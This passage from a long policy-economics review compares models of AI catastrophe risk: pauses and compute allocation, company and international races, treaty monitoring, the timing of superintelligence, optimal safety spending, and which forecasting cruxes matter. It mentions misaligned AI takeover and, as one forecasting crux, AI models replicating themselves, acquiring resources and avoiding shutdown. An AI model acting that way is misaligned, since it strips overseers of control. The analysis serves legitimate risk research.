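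If safety research produced nothing, some slowdowns would do harm. Cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at every level of capability. Requiring the company to do research with models 21 months old would raise the probability by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the probability by 4.7 points, because chips would accumulate during the pause and the company would later pass through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit assumes that training danger rises only in proportion to speed. If danger rises faster than that, the accumulated chips could make the pause harmful.

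Gan also tried ten versions of how safety research works, adjusting each policy to use a year of delay.

| Policy | Change in probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Pause that moves research compute to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Monthly cap on hazard | Between a rise of 24 and a fall of 74 |
| Research only with older models | Between a rise of 12 and a fall of 36 |

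Moving compute into safety research early lowers the risk in all ten versions. The cap delays development mostly near the end, so it has the best result of any policy in one version and the worst in another.

The case for pausing early also depends fairly little on when safety research is most productive. Even if its productivity triples during the takeoff, it is best to start a 12-month pause immediately. The best starting time moves to month 9.2 only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for later models. In that case, waiting until month 9.2 reduces the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately.

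### Companies racing each other

A company that chooses to slow down bears the commercial cost alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a prize that tends to go to whoever finishes first, where a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. If they race, they complete the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1 percent.

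Each company races because it wants the prize and because it bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the prize before removing the second motive closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. That share depends on which motive is removed first, because the two reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 44 percent if it is 25 percent.

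If only one company adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would if every company adopted it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such an accord doesn't slow the race.

The racing result applies to a narrower range of cases than its headline suggests. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their compute into research. No contest strength produces that split if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, and at those levels the model cannot reproduce the race it is meant to explain.

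### How long could two countries keep a pause?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country, six months behind the leader. This country initially gets about four-fifths of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries. That source runs out as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to draw level with a leader that halted. The two countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months and continue safety research.

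The leader and the follower both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the sooner the follower would catch up if it secretly resumed. Catching up would take 12 months if it resumed at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have that long to discover the breach and respond.

The agreement has to deter cheating at a price both countries will pay. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. Inspectors who make m findings a month catch a cheat within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

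mw ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.0556. Together these conditions require w to be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which at least one country no longer supports the agreement.

| Assumption changed | Months in which the agreement has support |
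|---|---|
| None | 0 to 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 0 to 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | None |
| Responding to a breach takes two months | 0 to 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 0 to 10.9 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 0 to 19.1 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | None |
| Leader would get 60 percent of control after a race, not 50 | 0 to 2.9 |
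| Follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 0 to 25.5 |
| Risks come from the takeoff model | 6.1 to 10.4 |
| The same, with a full-speed risk of 25 percent | 0 to 0.1 |

In every row, the time available to respond shrinks as the pause goes on, and support ends well before month 60. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would need support to last that long because its pause is five years. (The second row shows 31.8 because the model stops applying there, so close to the scheduled restart. With a longer pause, support would probably last until about month 37.) The rows differ in whether an agreement can begin at all. Monitoring costs only 74 percent above the baseline would be enough to prevent one.

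The last two rows show that more danger does not always make agreement easier. In the baseline, governments expect a 40 percent risk if both race and 10 percent if both pause. In the takeoff model, these risks are 80 and 2.3 percent. At 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. With Gan's payoffs, a country would restart only if the risk from racing were below 70 percent. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months of the pause. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less and the countries will not pay for enough monitoring.

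Two assumptions behind every row make long pauses look worse. The first is that compute keeps growing. If an agreement also froze each country's stock of chips, the catch-up time would stay constant. The second is that a cheating country can secretly use its entire research programme. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, says the plan's team expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In Gan's model, research speed depends on the square root of compute, so the remaining 1.5 percent would support research at about an eighth of the normal speed. The team calculates that a hidden programme of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

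A long pause would then depend more on politics than on catch-up times. The essay describes the deal's collapse as the greatest danger of moving too slowly, and notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

### How a rival reverses the ranking of policies

A policy that lowers risk when one country is considered alone can raise it when a rival is included. For the leader alone, a monthly cap on hazard lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower races at full speed, the same cap raises the risk of a catastrophe in either country from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most at high levels of capability, where the hazard is greatest, which gives the follower time to reach those levels with less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

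These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect the rest of the world. Gan also reports results assuming that each country's danger lasts until it completes its own takeoff.

| Policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both takeoffs run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
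| Leader obeys a monthly cap | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The cap does not lower the global risk in either column. The three policies in the bottom rows lower it in both, but by very different amounts. A one-year pause by the leader lowers the risk by 51 points under one assumption and 5 under the other, a larger difference than most changes to the model's numbers produce. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, the 94 percent figure would fall to 62 percent.

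Coordination among companies within one country can also fail when there is a foreign rival. If the leading country's companies chose their research share together as though they had no rival, they would set it so low that the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

### How long a delay is worth its cost?

Gan counts the services that customers lose during a delay but not the people who die while waiting for what advanced AI might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes those deaths central. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work emphasized the interests of future generations, here considers only people already alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In the simplest version, launching it raises average life expectancy whenever the chance of catastrophe is below

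1 − (years expected without it / years expected with it).

If superintelligence made lives about 33 times as long, that limit would be 97 percent. More elaborate models include safety progress, a preference for earlier benefits, and the declining value of each extra year of life. For many parameter settings, the best strategy in these models is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

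Bostrom tabulates the best delay against the initial risk and the rate of safety progress. A stripped-down calculation with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Let p be the risk of launching today, s the rate at which research reduces that risk, and μ the rate at which people now alive die. Waiting t years is worth

e^(−μt) × (1 − p × e^(−st)),

which is highest at t = ln(p(s + μ)/μ)/s, or at zero if that is negative. The table gives the best delay in years when μ is 1 percent a year.

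| Risk falls each year by | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| 10% | 0 | 7.9 | 20.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A higher initial risk never shortens the best delay, but harder alignment can lengthen or eliminate it. At an initial risk of 20 percent, the best delay roughly doubles if safety research progresses at 10 percent a year instead of 50, but waiting is pointless if it progresses at 1 percent. Two people can therefore agree that alignment is very hard and draw opposite conclusions about slowing down. The fitted productivity in Gan's model removes 64 percent of later hazard in a year. This falls between the last two rows, where the best delay is between one and six years at every level of risk shown.

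The calculation also depends on whose interests count. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the downside of waiting is the chance that another disaster ends civilization first. If μ is 0.1 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 7.9 to 29 years. For a 5 percent risk, it rises from zero to 16 years. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says Bostrom planned to analyse this perspective too but left it out for length, and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

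In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. An earlier model, from Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), gives some support to both sides. In it, a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then tempt such people to launch sooner, cancelling some of the benefit.

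### Six weeks that become two or three days

A pause in training can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it would postpone training its next model by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities and estimated a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate.

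Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. The same modelling suggests that doing so throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

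In a rough calculation using Gan's model at the fitted productivity, stopping all capability research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff would reduce a 75 percent risk by about four percentage points. A delay of two and a half days would reduce it by about a quarter of a point. An analyst who entered Anthropic's pause as six weeks rather than two and a half days would therefore overstate its benefit roughly seventeenfold.

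### Objections to the calibrated scenarios

All of Gan's papers start from the same illustrative example, so their agreement adds little evidence. Other forecasters put the risk far below 75 percent. Gan cites the group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The minimum productivity of 0.57 stays the same if the risk estimate changes, provided the cap changes too. The 18.9 months for an international pause come from separate inputs about national interests. Gan says no evidence is available for two of the most important inputs, the value each government places on survival and on strategic control.

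Some of the favourable results also depend on safety knowledge keeping its value as AI improves. If half of it became useless over the takeoff, the policy of learning for a year and then developing would be favourable only if safety research were more productive than the fitted value implies. The calibration already assumes that a year of early research protects every later model.

Enforcing a cap on hazard would require measuring the hazard. AI Futures Project warned in August that companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and that a government could abuse a policy based on judgment calls. It still considered a cap on assessed risk the ideal policy if done well. By December, Lifland favoured limits on the compute used for AI research and was pointing readers to a newer post from the group, which argues that capping assessed risk is the wrong way to slow AI at present. Inspectors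 can count chips without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, but they would still have to decide which computing jobs count as research.

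## Does recommended safety spending change with the risk estimate?

A country can pay for safety work instead of slowing AI development, or do both. Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much the United States should pay in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million that American agencies routinely use as the value of a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

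This calculation gives the value of removing the whole risk with certainty. How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones includes in a model.

### The condition for optimal spending

A typical person divides income y between consumption and safety spending x. Extinction happens at the end of a period of T years with probability δ(x), or else the person goes on to enjoy a remaining life worth V. The person chooses x to maximize

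u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u is the benefit from consumption and β discounts the future. At the best x, one more dollar of safety spending gains as much in expected life as it loses in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. The elasticity η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more on safety. With an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so s is about 1.8 percent.

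For the full results, Jones specifies how risk responds to money:

δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Ts)).

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending could remove. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The baseline also sets T to ten years and gives no weight to future generations.

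### The amount moves, but the 1 percent claim holds

Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
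| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Period of 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Period of 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The recommended amount varies by a factor of five, from 5.9 to 29.5 percent of GDP, but every row supports the claim that at least 1 percent is justified. More effective spending can raise or lower the amount. If safety work achieves little, it isn't worth spending much on, and if it achieves a lot, a smaller budget is enough to get most of the risk reduction.

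The switching values for the 1 percent claim follow from Jones's equations. With everything else at the baseline, the claim fails if the initial risk is below 0.26 percent, if spending can remove less than 13 percent of the risk, if spending a year's GDP removes less than 16 percent of the removable part, or if a life is worth less than $2.6 million. The claim holds for any period between 5 and 20 years.

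Below these values, spending soon drops to zero. Jones shows that the first dollar is worth spending only if, approximately,

ξ × T × W > 1,

where W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 3. Without the approximation it is 4.2, so spending reaches zero when the initial risk falls to 0.24 percent. A person who believes the risk is 0.24 percent should spend nothing, and one who believes it is 0.26 percent should spend 1 percent of GDP.

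### Ten million simulations

Jones then varies the assumptions together in a Monte Carlo simulation. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Every value in each range is equally likely.

| Result of 10 million runs | Baseline ranges | One future generation counts | Initial risk up to 10% |
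|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, % of GDP | 8.1 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Runs where the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The choice of 1 percent of GDP as the threshold hardly matters, because recommended spending falls between zero and 1 percent in fewer than 2 percent of the baseline runs. Lowering the threshold to any spending at all would raise the share of runs that meet it from 65 to 67 percent.

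Jones attributes the recommendations of zero spending to low risk combined with ineffective spending. A rough recalculation that keeps the period and the value of life at their baselines shows how much each of these two factors contributes.

| Parameter | Zero-spending runs when it is in its lowest fifth | When it is in its highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| ξ, what a year's GDP achieves | 77% | 9% |
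| φ, share of the risk that money can remove | 67% | 16% |
| δ₀, initial risk | 67% | 16% |

No single parameter produces all the zeros, but ξ has the most influence, and two of the three parameters describe how effective spending is. Someone disputing the 1 percent claim therefore gains more by questioning what the money would achieve than by questioning the risk.

As with the safeguard in the example model, a government that must set its spending in advance should go by the average outcome rather than the share of runs. With Jones's distributions, a ten-year period and a value of $10 million per life, the single amount that maximizes expected welfare is about 12 percent of GDP.

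The share of runs also depends heavily on the distribution chosen for ξ. Giving equal weight to every value from 0 to 0.99 assumes that spending a year's GDP would, on average, remove half of the removable risk. If ξ instead ranges from 0.001 to 0.99, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the best spending is zero in nearly four runs out of five, so the 1 percent claim no longer holds in most cases. A government that had to choose in advance should still spend about 2.5 percent of GDP.

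### How effective would the spending be?

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called Jones's paper "admirably bold" but questioned its evidence on effectiveness. His *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025) puts two question marks over the step where Jones sets the elasticity at 0.01, a value Jones calls plausible but offers no data for. That value implies spending about $1,000 per person, while the full model's baseline implies nearly $14,000 because it uses an elasticity of 0.275. In the simple formula, the 1 percent claim fails if the elasticity is below about 0.0056, just over half of Jones's guess.

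Jones concedes in the August 2025 slides that the simple calculation is incomplete without an estimate of how effective mitigation is. The simulations vary effectiveness across nearly its whole range, which shows the result for each value but not which values are more likely. Jones ends the slides by asking which strategies would work.

Lashkari also doubts the surveys behind the risk estimate, citing their wording and respondents' overconfidence. These doubts matter less for the 1 percent claim. If the lower survey median of 5 percent referred to the coming decade, it would have to be about 19 times too high before the claim failed, with the other baseline values unchanged. Lashkari also draws a comparison with climate change, where the trends are more predictable. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on preventing and limiting climate damage, so Jones's minimum is not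 unusual for a large threat.

Another objection is that someone averse to unknown probabilities might plan for the worst plausible case, as Lashkari suggests the model could allow. That rule implies spending nothing if the worst case includes safety work that achieves nothing, even though planning for the worst seems like a reason to spend more.

Government spending on asteroid defence suggests a much lower value of life than Jones uses. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to reduce the ten-year chance of an asteroid destroying its population by 0.0012 percentage points. Across 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for the years left after the danger has passed. With the lower value, Jones's model would recommend no spending unless the initial risk exceeded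 about 2.4 percent. Chevalier does not conclude that the lower value is right, because the public may misjudge small probabilities and each country gains from leaving the expense to others. The second problem is worse for AI because a country that holds back on AI also gives up income.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging a risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. In Jones's model, this effect comes only from risks that the spending cannot reduce. If other threats added a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, the baseline spending recommendation would fall from 15.8 to about 13 percent. A higher AI risk still raises recommended spending, because there is more risk that spending can remove.

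The strongest competing use of the money may be global health. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) noted that some charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the value Jones places on a life. The reply was that Jones follows the standard method for American policy, which counts American lives. The objection shows that passing a cost-benefit test does not make AI safety the best use of a dollar.

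Actual spending is so low that the exact recommendation hardly affects whether to increase it. DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a reprinted *New York Times* article, cites an estimate of just over $100 million worldwide in 2024, about 0.03 percent of what Jones considers justified. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". How much of a 3,000-fold increase researchers could use productively again depends on ξ.

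Lashkari's last major objection is that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI advances. These proposals may therefore delay growth and medical progress as well as cost money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers the related question of whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research, and reaches the same answer at a full-speed risk of 75 or 25 percent.

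### Whether to develop AI at all

Jones (2023) had earlier asked how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for the benefits of AI. The answers in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, range from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

The main reason is a parameter called γ, which sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls by half if γ is 1, by three quarters if γ is 2 and by seven eighths if γ is 3. The benefit from consuming c is

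u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ is 1. The constant ū is set so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. With γ at 2, the benefit is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. With γ at 1 it has no upper limit.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a constant yearly chance of extinction. It is worth running until a year of life is worth

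growth rate / yearly risk

years of consumption. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, this ratio is 10. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accept a one-in-three chance of extinction and become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, below today's value of 6, and society should never start. The switching value is 1.67 percent a year for every γ.

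The second model has a single risk at the start, followed by permanently faster growth. Developing AI is worthwhile if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI).

The table gives this cutoff for AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and for a "singularity" that immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. In the columns with longer lives, AI also cuts yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

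| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Singularity | Singularity, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than 10 percent growth, but longer lives raise the cutoff to more than a quarter. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year plus the mortality rate, so halving mortality lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. That alone gives a cutoff of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, for any γ. If the 1 percent is replaced with −0.45 percent, as it might be for someone who cares a lot about future people, the cutoff is 1 − 0.05/0.55, or 91 percent. Without the gain in lifespan, caring more about the future lowers the cutoff for a singularity, from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2.

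When γ is 2 or 3, the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent fall between the cutoff without longer lives and the cutoff with them. People who agree about the risk and γ can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one expects AI to cure diseases and the other doesn't. People may also differ in γ. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones notes that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

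A separate model shows the same sensitivity to γ. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction falls from 45 percent when γ is 1 to 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5. Part of that fall comes from an assumption that isn't in their table. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing, so when γ is 1.5, more wealth would bring them almost no benefit. Jones's value for a year of life implies a multiple of 16, which would raise the tolerable risk at that γ to about 16 percent.

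The answer also changes when *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* assumes that the economy would keep growing at 2 percent a year without AI. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI is no longer worth starting.

### Why one conclusion is more robust

Changing γ affects the development decision much more than the spending decision. If the value of life stays at $10 million, raising γ from 1 to 3 lowers the baseline recommendation in the spending model from about 18 to 14 percent of GDP. In the development model, it lowers the acceptable risk from about 35 to 1.9 percent.

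The spending decision is a trade between today's consumption and survival, and we can see how people make that trade when they accept risky jobs or pay for safer cars. The development decision requires putting a value on wealth many times greater than anyone has had, and we can infer little about that value from people's choices. A small difference in how fast the benefits of extra consumption diminish becomes enormous when consumption rises 55-fold.

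The conclusions also differ in how much the risk estimate must change to overturn them. In the spending model's baseline, the risk could fall by almost three quarters and the 1 percent claim would still hold. In the development model, common estimates of the risk lie among the cutoffs, so ordinary disagreement about the risk can reverse the decision.

The claim about spending is robust only if safety work costs money but doesn't reduce AI's benefits. If the most effective safety measure is to delay AI, the recommendation has to account for the growth and longer lives that people would forgo, so it also depends on γ and future mortality.

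## Which unknowns are most worth resolving?

Research could reduce uncertainty about some of the assumptions behind these decisions, such as how hard alignment is or how much safety work achieves. An unknown is worth resolving only if some possible answer would change the decision and someone can find the answer in time. An input can account for most of the variance in a risk estimate without meeting either condition, so the most influential input isn't always the best one to study first.

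### The expected value of perfect information

Suppose a government chooses an action a and suffers loss(a, X), where X stands for all the uncertain inputs. With no further research, it should pick the action with the lowest expected loss. If it could learn X first, it could pick the best action for each case. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between the two expected losses:

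EVPI = min E[loss(a, X)] − E[min loss(a, X)],

where "min" means the loss from the best available action. For a single input Y, the formula becomes

EVPI(Y) = min E[loss(a, X)] − E[min E[loss(a, X) | Y]].

Here the government learns Y, averages over everything it still doesn't know, and then chooses. Neither value can be negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns.

In the example model, adopting the safeguard causes a loss equal to 0.07 of the harm from a catastrophe. Rejecting it causes a loss of P on the same scale, which averages 0.17 if the inputs are independent and each input's three values are equally likely. The government should therefore adopt the safeguard.

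Suppose it learns M, alignment difficulty, before choosing. If M is low, P averages 0.03 and the government should reject the safeguard. If M is central or high, P averages 0.12 or 0.36 and it should adopt. The expected loss falls to

(0.03 + 0.07 + 0.07) / 3 = 0.0567,

a gain of 0.0133. The government should be willing to pay up to that much to learn M, which is about a fifth of the price of the safeguard.

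Learning only D or only C gains nothing, because the government would adopt the safeguard anyway. P still averages 11.3 percent with D at its lowest value and 13.6 percent with C at its highest. Learning all three inputs gains 0.0136, and M accounts for about 98 percent of that. The rest comes from the one combination with central M where P is 6.4 percent, and the wrong decision loses very little in that case.

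The next table gives the value of learning each input, as a percentage of the harm, for safeguards at four prices.

| Cost of the safeguard | M alone | D alone | C alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 7% | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.36 |
| 16% | 5.67 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 5.74 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |

M accounts for 82 percent of the variance of P in every row, but in two rows learning M alone has no value because it wouldn't change the decision. A safeguard that costs 3 percent is worth having even if alignment is easy, and one that costs 40 percent isn't worth having even if alignment is hard. Information is most valuable when the decision is close, as it is when the safeguard costs 16 percent.

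### How accurate must a study be?

Research rarely reveals an input's exact value. Suppose a study reports either that alignment is easy (M is low) or that it isn't, and is right 80 percent of the time in both cases. If the study reports that alignment is easy, the chance that M is low rises from one third to two thirds. P then averages 10 percent, which is still above 7 percent. The study is therefore worth nothing, because the government should adopt the safeguard whatever the result.

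To change the decision, the study would have to be right more than 89 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy it would be worth 0.007, about half as much as perfect knowledge of M. The threshold is so high because wrongly rejecting the safeguard is far worse, on average, than wrongly adopting it. The study may not be able to reach that accuracy if systems with the wrong goals can pass today's tests.

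### Two groups that disagreed about AI risk

Nobody has published a calculation of this kind for the real inputs to AI risk, but researchers have measured which discoveries would change people's estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023.

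Eleven of the 22 participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about the risk. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate contributed little even to that small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public to AI in those months.

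Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't seem to explain it either, because the medians were still 1 and 32 percent when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity.

### Scoring the questions

The participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Each participant estimated the chance of the event in question and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, usually in about ten minutes.

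The institute calls its first score "value of information", but it measures an expected change in belief and involves no decision. If p is someone's current probability and q the probability after an answer, the size of the change is

K(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The score is the average of K over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. The researchers then divide it by the maximum possible score, which is the score for learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For example, a person who puts the risk at 25 percent might see a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent, and would raise it to 29.7 percent if the event didn't happen. Asking whether the event will happen scores about 5 percent of the maximum, which is typical of the best question for each concerned participant. For skeptics, the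 typical best question scored nearly 10 percent.

A separate score measures how far an answer would narrow the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities are a and b, their disagreement works out as

(a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b).

The score is the expected fall in this quantity, using a compromise between the two people's forecasts of the event.

The top question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one of its two versions, it was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, while no other question was best for more than seven pairs.

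Even so, it would settle only about 5 percent of the disagreement between the median pair. One of the pair, a skeptic with the alias Blake, put the risk at 0.2 percent and would hardly move either way. The other, Yael, put it at 22.9 percent and would go to 30.5 percent if METR found these abilities and 19.4 percent if it didn't. The expected gap between them shrinks by about one percentage point if we use the compromise forecast of a 22 percent chance that METR finds the abilities. At Yael's own forecast of 31.5 percent, the possible rise and fall in Yael's estimate cancel out on average, so the expected gap stays the same.

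Resolving some questions would push the groups further apart. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6 percent, but the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change. Both groups think this is unlikely, so the concerned participants will probably end up slightly more worried, which would widen the gap. Several commonly debated questions, including whether AI speeds up American economic growth by 2030 and whether the government requires testing before deployment, had no effect on the median member of either group.

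### Changing a belief and changing a decision

A question with a high information score may not help with a given decision. The table applies the 7 percent safeguard from the example to the concerned group's median answers. Its last column shows the value, as a percentage of the harm, of waiting for the answer before deciding, assuming waiting has no downside.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Information score, % of maximum | Value for the decision |
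|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| Two major powers declare war | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.4 | 0 |

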